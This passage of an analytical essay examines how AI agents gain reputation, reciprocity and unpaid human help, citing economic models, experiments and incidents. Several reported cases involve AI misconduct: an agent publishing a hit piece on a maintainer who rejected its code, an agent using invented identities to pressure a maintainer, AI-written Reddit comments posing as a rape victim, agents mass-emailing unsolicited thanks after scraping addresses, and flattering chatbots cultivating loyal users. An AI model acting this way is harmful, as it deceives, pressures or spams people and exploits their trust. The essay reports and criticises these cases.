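Kai Gritun's two weeks are about one-fiftieth of that time, but the two records aren't equivalent. The xz-utils attacker had become a trusted maintainer of one project, whereas Kai Gritun averaged barely one proposal per repository and, as far as anyone has reported, couldn't merge its own changes anywhere. No one has shown that it submitted harmful code or intended to.

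The pace still matters, because the $7,920 above assumed that a cheat loses its good name forever. If it can instead start again under a new name and rebuild an equally good record in T months, it loses only

δπ(1−δᵀ)/(1−δ)

With the same $80 and 0.99, the loss is about $1,700 if rebuilding the reputation takes two years and $79 if it takes one month. An agent that can quickly earn trust under a new name has less to lose by betraying the trust it already has, unless somebody connects the two names.

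Cabral shows that letting people change names easily also hurts honest newcomers. In his model, people who fail under one name return under another, so failures are overrepresented among newcomers. With the forum's figures of 95% and 60%, only 43% of new names would belong to careful contributors, although half of all contributors are careful. A community has good reason to make newcomers wait or prove themselves before giving them full rights.

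### Ten thousand points on Reddit

The discussion site Reddit gives each account a score called karma, which rises when other users upvote its posts and comments. Some Reddit forums accept posts only from accounts with enough karma. Tekofsky reports that Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 while it was commenting to collect karma during the AI Village's 2025 charity drive, and that the organisers replaced o1 with a newer model on day 13.

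Researchers at the University of Zurich got much further by hiding what they were doing. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, they opened 13 accounts and used them on r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes the method. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account published it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so the reply could be tailored to that person.

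Over four months the accounts published 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They also gained more than 10,000 karma, or about six points per comment. The researchers said no user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

Tailored replies won a delta 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, against 3% for ordinary users. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the lead over ordinary users. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared, leaving 478. If people tended to delete posts when the replies didn't persuade them, the reported success rates are too high.

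Some comments also relied on invented identities. The forum's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Readers who awarded a delta to one of these accounts may have been swayed by a made-up experience.

The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, and that these researchers had manipulated people instead of observing them. I think the moderators have the better case. Disclosure would have changed what the study measured, but the researchers could have tested an AI's arguments without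 having it claim to be a rape victim.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that after the public criticism, the university promised a fuller investigation and the researchers chose not to publish.

Reddit banned every account involved and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The accounts therefore lost the use of all 10,000 points at once. Honest users may also have been harmed. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans.

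A record like this costs little to build. At the 1.1 cents per post estimated earlier, 1,783 comments would cost about $20. Drafting 16 versions of each would bring that to about $310, roughly what the newsletter agent spent in three months. The researchers' time checking the comments would cost extra.

### Access first, money later

On eBay a good record earns a seller money directly, because the site shows it to people who are about to pay. None of the agents above had that advantage. Their records could first get them permission or attention they wouldn't otherwise have had. A good record could get o1 the right to post, and it could give a busy maintainer a reason to read an email from Kai Gritun, a stranger. The agents would have made money only if somebody had then donated or hired them.

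In open-source software, the most valuable kind of access is merge rights, which let a person put changes into the project's code. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) describes how some people became maintainers of OpenClaw. Vincent Koc got the founder's attention by working on security, and Brad Groux started with a plugin for Microsoft Teams. Neither route is an obvious way to make money, but a maintainer helps decide what goes into software that many people run.

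An operator who watches only for income would notice an agent's reputation late, because the agent may be able to post in restricted forums or change other people's software long before it earns any money.

### How a record feeds itself

A good record brings more dealings with other people, and each of those can add to the record. The eBay experiment suggests that this advantage is real but modest. Out of 100 lots, the established account would sell 63 and a new one 56. Earlier research by Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback, so the established account would collect about 32 ratings and the new one 28, a gain about an eighth faster.

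The feedback can be stronger where a site or its moderators set a threshold. If a forum requires a minimum amount of karma to post, a small difference in karma can determine whether an account can post there and collect votes on its posts.

OpenClaw contributors had badges showing how many merged pull requests they had, and maintainers treated the badges as a sign of trust. Koc says that people began copying other contributors' pull requests to raise their own counts. The copying made credentials like Kai Gritun's "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" less reliable, though there is no evidence that Kai Gritun copied any pull requests.

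Reputation also grows more slowly as a record gets longer. In the forum example, ten correct answers brought the probability that a contributor was careful to 99%, so the next hundred could hardly raise it. A long record helps mostly because more people see it. Resnick and colleagues cite a study of golf clubs sold on eBay that found sharply diminishing returns to positive ratings.

A better record also doesn't always lead to better work. Cabral describes a seller trying to pass for someone who never fails. The better its reputation, the more it has to lose, so it works harder until its first failure and then stops trying. He also describes a seller who only needs to prove that it isn't hopeless and can relax after its first success. An operator would have to know which of the two an agent resembled before relying on a good record to predict careful work.

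### How maintainers have responded

Open-source maintainers were among the first to deal with large numbers of agents seeking a reputation. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports of security flaws a week. He says some now get hundreds at once, and that one report can take a maintainer two to eight unpaid hours.

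Curl, a popular tool for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. He ended the payments and later reopened the reporting channel without them. Ending payments removes one reason to send bad reports, but it doesn't deter an agent that wants a reputation and expects to earn money from it later.

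Other projects set rules for AI contributions. Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, requires a human who can show that they understand the submitted code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, applied this rule when he rejected a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. As he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published a blog post accusing him of insecurity and prejudice. It apologised the next day, but the incident shows that an agent can attack a person's reputation without having much of one itself.

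The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which an agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

OpenClaw's maintainers now look for evidence about the contribution itself. They ask for the contributor's conversation with the AI, screenshots that prove somebody tested the change, and an explanation of the thinking behind it. Peter Steinberger, who created the project, doesn't mind whether a human or an AI wrote the code. Asking for this evidence seems better than counting merges, because a contributor must supply new evidence for each change. But the evidence takes longer to check, and an agent could presumably learn to produce convincing evidence too.

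Some projects have stopped taking outside code, and GitHub now lets maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from people they have invited. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue and tldraw refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. Such policies make it nearly impossible for an unknown agent to build a record in these projects. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) points out that they also shut out the stranger who happens to find and fix a bug.

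An invitation is a kind of vouching, because a trusted member has to decide that the newcomer deserves a place. A project could also hold members responsible for the people they invite. An agent would have to persuade a member to risk their own reputation by inviting it, or be run by someone who is already a member, so it can't get in just by producing more code.

Some maintainers don't want to ban AI contributions. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal program SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that the early AI fixes he saw were not worth merging, but that over the past year they have usually come close to what he needs, so a ban would now turn away useful help.

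Closing submissions also does little to prevent the kind of attack that worried Socket. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that the new limits reduce the number of poor submissions but do not solve the problem of trust. He thinks projects need more people to review code and tighter control over who can do what. The harmful versions of xz-utils came from an account that the project already trusted, so a rule admitting only trusted accounts would have let them through.

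## Do people repay an AI agent that does them favors?

An agent that answers a gardener's question may earn some goodwill, making her more willing to help it later. Goodwill is limited to people the agent has dealt with, while reputation can spread to others. If the newsletter agent later asks the gardener to mention the newsletter at her garden club, she has no legal obligation to do so, because she never agreed to it in exchange for the answer. If they had agreed on a swap, it would be barter, which tax rules can treat as income.

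### A debt nobody signed

Most people feel they ought to return favors. In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner hypothesized that this rule is part of every moral code. He distinguished the rule from the mere exchange of benefits, since two neighbors may trade favors for years only because each gains by it. The rule makes a difference when repaying brings no gain, for instance when a gardener who owes the agent a favor never expects to deal with it again.

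*Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, by another sociologist, Coleman (1988), treats such obligations as a resource. Somebody who does a favor holds what he called a credit slip. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, a slip is valuable only as far as its holder can trust the person who owes the favor. If the newsletter agent has helped 500 forum members, it holds 500 slips in Coleman's sense, though some of those members may not think they owe it anything.

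Pierre Bourdieu argued in *The Forms of Capital* (1986) that people can turn social ties into money, but slowly and at some loss. He measured the effort in working time, counting the hours spent both building a tie and converting it. The tie must exist well before anyone needs it, because the delay helps turn a plain debt into gratitude. If a neighbor mows your lawn and asks for a lift to the airport an hour later, he has more or less proposed a trade. If he mowed it last summer, you are more likely to see the lift as a kindness between friends, but he also risks you having forgotten the favor, since neither of you wrote it down.

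Bourdieu thought that a gift creates a bond partly because the giver has spent time and care on it. An AI agent can write 500 personal messages for $5.50, at the 1.1 cents per post estimated earlier. Recipients who know this may feel less grateful than they would for a handwritten note.

### When is it worth repaying?

Economists can explain a good deal of favor-trading without any moral rule. Suppose that in each period each of two parties needs a favor from the other with probability p. The favor is worth v to the one who receives it and costs the other c. If either refuses, the exchange ends for good. Each side can then expect to gain p(v−c) per period from keeping it going. With the discount factor δ from the discussion of reputation, all the future periods together are worth δp(v−c)/(1−δ) today, so repaying is worthwhile if

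c ≤ δp(v−c)/(1−δ)

Let δ be 0.95, v be 50 and c be 20. If p is 0.1, the right side is 57, and a person who would lose 57 by refusing will give up 20 to do the favor. If p falls to 0.02, the right side is 11.4, and the person stops repaying because the two need each other too rarely, even though each favor is worth as much as before. The break-even point is a p of about 0.035, or one favor about every 28 periods.

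An agent and a person seldom need each other equally often. Let the person need the agent with probability p and the agent ask the person with probability q. The person then repays if c ≤ δ(pv−qc)/(1−δ), which gives these results with the same v, c and δ:

| Chance that she needs the agent in a period | Chance that the agent asks her in a period | What the exchange is worth to her | Does she do a favor that costs 20? |
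|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 76 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 57 | Yes |
| 10% | 20% | 19 | No |
| 2% | 2% | 11.4 | No |
| 2% | Never again | 19 | No |

If an agent asks a person for favors twice as often as she needs it, she does none of them, even though she needs it fairly often. A person who rarely needs the agent refuses even if it promises never to ask again.

Doing favors takes an agent so little effort that it can get a great many people to owe it favors in return. But if it helps 1,000 forum members and only 20 of them expect to need it again soon, only those 20 have a self-interested reason to repay it.

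Even those 20 may have less reason than the formula implies. The value v should count only what the agent offers beyond the next best source of help. If a free chatbot would give the gardener 40 of the 50 units, then v is 10, and a favor that leaves her 20 units worse off is never worth doing. The formula also applies only if the agent stops helping people who refuse. An agent that answers questions on a public forum can hardly do that, since anyone can read the answers, so a gardener loses nothing by refusing.

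Friends in common can make people repay favors when two people alone would not. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, modelled this with favors too infrequent for any pair to keep up alone. In the case above, p is 0.02 and each tie is worth 11.4. If three people are all friends, each has two ties. Someone who refuses one friend loses that tie, and then loses the other, because a single tie worth 11.4 can't support a favor that means giving up 20. Refusing would lose her 22.8 in total, so she does the favor. In the networks that hold together in their model, any two people who exchange favors have a friend in common. They found high levels of this kind of support in 75 villages in rural India.

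An agent that answers strangers one at a time builds few triangles. The newsletter's 12 moderators may be an exception, since they presumably know one another. But some may volunteer because they care about gardening, not because they owe the agent anything. Even in a triangle, the other people may not mind when somebody lets the agent down.

People also help someone who is known to be helpful, even if they never received that help themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) calls this indirect reciprocity. For an agent, it depends on reputation, which has all the weaknesses already described.

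### Experiments on repaying a machine

The formula leaves out Gouldner's rule, and people may repay a machine simply because they feel they should. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested this with 76 people at Stanford. Each person first searched for information on a computer, and half got very useful results while half got mediocre ones. The computer then asked for help with a dull task, comparing colors on the screen so that it could build a palette suited to human eyes. Half did this task on the computer they had just used and half on an identical one.

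Among people who had received good help from a computer, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to another made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer (104.4 seconds against 60.3), made fewer mistakes and reported feeling happier. Among people who had received poor help, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved.

Each of the four groups had only about 19 people, and the favor they returned was tiny. The computer's useful search led people to work for it 44 seconds longer. This is evidence that people can feel some obligation to a machine, but it is weak evidence about whether they would spend an evening helping one.

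*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test because money was at stake. People played economic games with either a human or an AI agent, for points that converted into real money. The project included nine experiments, according to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, which supports research. In the Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player.

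The two players meet only once, so the second has no future favors to lose. In the formula, p is therefore zero, and a purely selfish player would always take the 100. In the United States, 75% of second players shared the points when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had.

The gap arose because participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI. Distrust doesn't explain it, since they expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human and knew, by the time they chose, that it had trusted them.

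In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American sample. In Japan, 66% of second players repaid a human and 56% repaid an AI. Across the Trust game and a second game, Japanese participants who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

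The paper's summary describes the exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is a little too strong. The gap of ten percentage points there isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The evidence better supports a smaller gap in Japan than in the United States.

Both sets of data predate ChatGPT, and the AI in the games had no use for its points. Participants read that the AI was aware of the points, but they read nothing about a person who would lose money if it got none. People might treat the newsletter agent better if they knew that refusing it would hurt a small business.

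Newer experiments have had more mixed results. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated with a human partner 52% of the time and with an AI partner 49% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. But among people who didn't cooperate, those with an AI partner were more often trying to exploit it, while those with a human partner were more often protecting themselves because they expected the partner to defect.

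In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 participants each play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting. The machine partners were agents built on large language models, and they could talk with participants before each round. The results discussed here come from the sessions in which participants knew whether their partner was a machine.

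Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of three characters. "Cooperative" agents tried to help their human partner and kept every promise. "Selfish" agents looked after themselves. "Fair" agents weighed both sides' interests, leaned slightly toward their own, and sometimes broke a promise. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other humans, but significantly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents.

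The result for the cooperative agents is the most relevant to goodwill. Participants rated them as more likable and more trustworthy than humans, but still took advantage of them. An operator who surveyed the newsletter's readers might likewise find that they love the agent but learn very little about how many would do it a favor.

The fair agents reasoned and talked differently from the cooperative ones in general, so their occasional broken promises may not be what won people over. These results therefore don't show that an agent should break promises now and then. People also broke promises to the fair agents more often than they did to humans, but the fair agents made up for it by reaching more agreements.

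*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. It argues that responding to what a partner does is separate from feeling obliged to repay that partner. An agent that steadily trades favors with the same people only needs them to respond to what it does. But if an agent helps somebody once and asks for something a year later, it needs that person to feel obliged to repay it, and the evidence that people feel this way is much weaker.

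### The thank-you emails of December 2025

People in these experiments received something they could use. In December 2025 the organisers of the AI Village, whose agents had raised money for charity earlier that year, told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week. Nobody had asked for these acts, and each counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

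The agents mostly sent emails thanking programmers and teachers for their work. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page, reports 157 acts by Christmas Day. The agents carefully checked that Gmail had sent each message, but finding out whether anyone liked it was much harder. The page mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada. A Claude model wrote this account, which warns of possible errors, so the exact figures may be off.

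One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced it through the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Six minutes later, it had sent him several paragraphs of gratitude.

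Pike swore at the people responsible, attacked the AI industry for its spending and the damage he thinks it does, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered the email he got with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kind.

In the formula's terms, the thanks had no value to Pike, or negative value, since he had to open and read them. Sending them also took almost no effort, which Bourdieu would have expected to matter. The chair-caner's reply suggests that Willison goes too far in holding that thank-you notes from AI systems can't possibly feel meaningful. The programmers who complained weren't typical recipients, since famous programmers get a lot of email. People who are mildly pleased by a message also rarely post about it,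 but one warm reply is still very little for 157 acts.

On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and soon extended the ban to proposals and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, conceded that they should probably have made the change sooner. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith still defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. Because of their emails, the agents lost the freedom to contact people first, even to offer help that somebody might have wanted.

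### Agent, operator or developer?

Pike directed his anger at people rather than at the agent. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, did the same after receiving a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. He addressed his sarcastic reply, *Thanks AI!*, to "'AI' purveyors". Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such emails. Anthropic had developed the model but had nothing to do with the experiment, which a nonprofit called Sage was running. Abramov, unusually, gave his complaint to the agent to pass on.

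There is less evidence about whether people repay only the agent that helped them. Fogg and Nass's participants gave more help to the computer that had helped them than to an identical one, so their gratitude was tied to that particular computer. Participants in Japan also repaid a second computer if it was the same brand as the first, but not if it was a different brand. Meineri, Dupré and colleagues note that earlier experiments on favors between humans suggest people repay only the person who did the favor, though those experiments weren't designed to test this.

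Who can use the gardener's goodwill depends on whom she is grateful to. If she is grateful to the agent under the name she knows, her gratitude may last if the model is replaced without her noticing, but not if the name changes. If she is grateful to the newsletter's owner, the owner can replace the agent and ask her for the favor personally. If she credits Claude, she might buy a subscription from Anthropic, which helps neither the agent nor its operator.

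### Favors between agents

The same condition for exchanging favors applies to an agent deciding whether to help a person. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that reciprocity with humans makes sense for an AI only while humans have something to offer it, and that far more capable AIs would gain little from it. Today's agents still need people for many things, such as access to forums and the money to run, though other agents can also do them favors.

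In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) looked for such favors in small simulated worlds. Each world had six agents, all built on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and ran for up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it used its model, and dropped out permanently at zero. The agents could earn more energy only by solving the three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. They could also send one another energy, but nobody told them to.

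In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers. These averaged about 1.6 units, or half a day's basic charge, so most must have been small. But 34 went to an agent that didn't have enough to pay its next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient was still running after the charge fell due. In two of the worlds, no agent gave anything. The agents also made loans and promised one another access to the puzzles. In the six worlds where an elected agent handed out the work, they made ten such promises, kept four and clearly broke one.

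Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to one, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. That fits the formula, because energy that nobody needs has a v of zero. The agents still bargained over access to the puzzles, which remained scarce. They made 36 promises of access and kept nine.

These worlds are few, and a gift that keeps another agent running isn't necessarily a loan or a repayment, since the giver may get nothing back. Developers can also train agents to reciprocate. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes "Reciprocators", programs that learn by trial and error and try to steer other learning programs toward outcomes that benefit both. In simple games, they got several kinds of partners to cooperate and resisted exploitation by more sophisticated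 ones.

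## Will people work for an AI agent for nothing?

Some people will, though usually not because they owe the agent a favor. The newsletter agent's 12 moderators, for instance, may simply like gardening.

Such help matters because people can do things that software can't. A person can carry boxes into a room, sign a lease, receive a code on a phone, or assure a friend that a strange invitation is genuine. The agents in the AI Village, the project behind the two charity drives, have often needed someone to do these things. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an agent that couldn't publish an online invitation because the site required verification by text message. Most of the agents also failed the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a guest at an event that year held a coat hanger up to the camera, and three agents confidently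 misidentified it, one as a utility knife, another as a cloth or strap, and the third as a blank white rectangle.

People help an agent for different reasons. The operator and its staff help because the agent is their project. Onlookers enjoy watching and step in when it gets stuck. Some volunteers care about a cause the agent serves, such as cleaning up a park, while others are attached to the AI itself.

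People's reasons for helping an agent affect what else it could ask them to do. Someone who signed up to pick up litter probably won't moderate a gardening newsletter, but someone devoted to a particular AI might do many things it suggests. The operator's staff can often do the most, but the agent didn't recruit them, so their help shouldn't count as a resource it has gathered.

### Twenty-three people in a park

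In May 2025 the AI Village's four agents took on the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a machine-written account, puts attendance at about 25, but the project's staff give 23 in both their recap and a later report on the year.

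The agents wrote the story, an interactive science fiction called "Resonance". They also made the slides, a website and a sign-up form, and promoted the event on Twitter. When a slide turned out to be incomplete during the show, Claude Opus 4 rewrote it while the audience waited.

People supplied much of the rest. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget, and the agents spent weeks using it to look for a venue. One venue quoted them $7,500. Staff finally told them to give up and pick a public park. The agents also spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that had never existed, although several people told them so.

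The project's chat was still open to the public, and its users did many small jobs for the agents. They coached them through picture puzzles, reported that the sign-up form didn't work, and taught them to paste links instead of retyping them. One user offered to phone a library for the agents, then pointed out that they could book online. Staff also provided someone to stream the event.

The agents did recruit their own host. Claude Opus emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed to host. But Larissa Schiavo had already answered a tweet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so she hosted instead, reading out the slides in the park while the audience voted on what should happen next. Three people said yes to a specific request, but all three had presumably taken an interest in the project beforehand, so this doesn't show how strangers would respond.

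The other people in the park were mostly an audience, so counting all 23 as volunteers would overstate how many people worked for the agents. The agents also played no part in getting the free pizza. A nearby group happened to offer its leftovers while the agents were discussing how to order some.

### Thirteen sign-ups for a cleanup

In August 2025 the organisers introduced "human use", a formal way for agents to request help from people in the physical world. The agents' first big idea was a "Global Data Mosaic". Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a plan for time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and surveys of public infrastructure. According to AI Digest, the agents then failed for two days to share a working form for people's submissions.

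In February 2026, the organisers gave the agents a more modest project, which was to adopt a park and get it cleaned. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, the agents used public complaints about litter to choose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They formally requested human helpers for both parks, but nobody replied. A Claude model wrote this summary, which includes a warning that it may contain mistakes.

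A volunteer with the username bearsharktopus-dev found the project anyway. She publicised it on Tumblr, started organising a group for the Bronx, and cleaned a park in Philadelphia by herself. She sent the agents a report with before-and-after photographs, which gave the project its first documented cleanup.

The agents' writing also brought in at least one person, who mentioned their article about why parks stay dirty. But their instructions for Devoe Park gave the address of a different park three miles away, and the agents noticed the mistake only two days before the event.

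By that Friday the agents had 13 sign-ups, ten for Devoe Park and three for San Francisco. They postponed the San Francisco event because the city's parks department had asked for three to four weeks' notice, so at most ten of the 13 could have joined the cleanup planned for the weekend. The volunteer from Tumblr was bringing a group of four, which may make up a large share of the ten.

The summary describes the agents as "successfully recruiting real humans to clean a park", but it covers only the days before the event. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) has better evidence, a message in which a staff member confirmed to the agents the following Monday that the cleanup events "happened over the weekend". Neither page reports how many people turned up or how much they cleaned, so the only cleanup described in any detail is the one in Philadelphia, which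 the agents hadn't planned.

Snow may have hindered the planned cleanup at Devoe Park. Bronx Community Board 7's *Parks Committee Minutes* (2026) record complaints made three days beforehand that nobody had cleared the park's paths. The minutes don't mention the cleanup.

AI Digest concludes that people engage better when they choose to take part than when agents formally ask them. One week is weak evidence for this. The formal requests may have reached hardly anyone, while the Tumblr posts reached people who already followed their author. The Tumblr posts were also requests for help, but they came from a human.

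### AI against professional canvassers

Experiments give a clearer picture of how well an AI can ask people for help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered a £1,000 prize to the best of them.

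Participants had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
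|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI therefore raised about three times as much extra money per conversation as the canvassers did. Most of its lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher, but donors gave 13p more on average.

The sample is large, and Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to partners at random, so the result is good evidence about this task. But the task is very different from giving up a Saturday to pick up litter. Participants were giving away part of a small bonus they had just received, and they were already being paid to sit and talk. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

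The setting also suited the AI. In related experiments on political opinions, AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. An agent that posts an appeal on a forum can't count on people reading 294 words, or reading several replies.

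Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. This suggests that an agent may still be able to persuade people after disclosing that it is an AI. However, people can accept an AI's argument without feeling that they should do anything for the AI, and in the experiments on favors, many people treated an AI partner worse than a human one.

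Kozobarich reports that when the AI Village's agents ran a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they feared people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they concentrated on official donation links and public receipts. They put more effort into these than into reaching donors. The ban on contacting people first, which followed the thank-you emails, also kept them from asking for donations in the most direct way.

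An agent can get around some of these difficulties by persuading one well-connected person. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants and persuaders were strangers to each other, and that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. The Tumblr volunteer could ask her own friends and followers to come to the Bronx, which the agents could not do.

### People attached to the AI itself

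That volunteer seems to have cared about the AI project as well as the litter. In the tags on her Tumblr post, she wrote that the project "feels like what I've always wanted AI to be". She called AI "just a machine" but thought people could still see it as a friend.

Many users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, felt more strongly. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, some describing GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again, with petitions and the slogan #keep4o, but OpenAI removed it as planned.

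The first campaign's unpaid campaigners helped keep a model available for about six months. But they were also customers who could cancel their subscriptions, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to listen. By the second campaign, few customers still used the model.

There's no good evidence that GPT-4o sought this support. People can become attached to a chatbot because its training made it warm and agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and admitted it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. If training rewards answers that users like, a model may win their loyalty without any plan to use that loyalty. GPT-4o also had no evident way to direct the campaigners to another task, so their support largely fails the test that an agent must be able to direct a resource.

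*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the discussion site LessWrong, describes something closer to work. Lopez collected cases in which a chatbot, often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona and kept it up in conversation. The users posted the persona's writings online and argued for AI rights. Some also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez calls many of these relationships parasitic because she thinks the persona spreads at the user's expense.

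Her essay documents a real pattern of behavior, but it relies heavily on public posts, which can't show how common the pattern is. It is also hard to tell whether the user or the model started it. A user who talks to a chatbot about awakened machines may get a reply that calls on them to spread the word, because the model is continuing the user's story. People copy chain letters too, so the copying isn't evidence of intent in the model. Still, whatever the cause, an operator should want to know if an agent is asking readers to pass its messages on.

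### What is the help worth?

An operator who wanted to put volunteers into a budget could use an imputed price. Independent Sector, an association of American nonprofits, publishes a value for a volunteer hour, based on average wages plus an allowance for benefits. Its figure for 2024 was $34.79. If all 13 people who signed up for the cleanups had worked for two hours, their time would have been worth

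13 × 2 × $34.79 = $904.54

A second price comes from RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, where AI agents hire people for physical tasks at hourly rates the people set. Reece Rogers, a reporter for the magazine *Wired*, listed himself at $20 an hour, then cut his rate to $5 when no work came. The $20 was therefore an asking price, and the rate agents would pay may be lower.

The table uses both rates. Its last row assumes that the same share of people who signed up for Devoe Park came as at the AI Village's event in June 2026, where 15 people came after more than 70 had said they would.

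| Who worked for two hours | Hours | At $34.79 an hour | At $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 who signed up | 26 | $905 | $520 |
| The ten who signed up for Devoe Park | 20 | $696 | $400 |
| Two of those ten | 4 | $139 | $80 |

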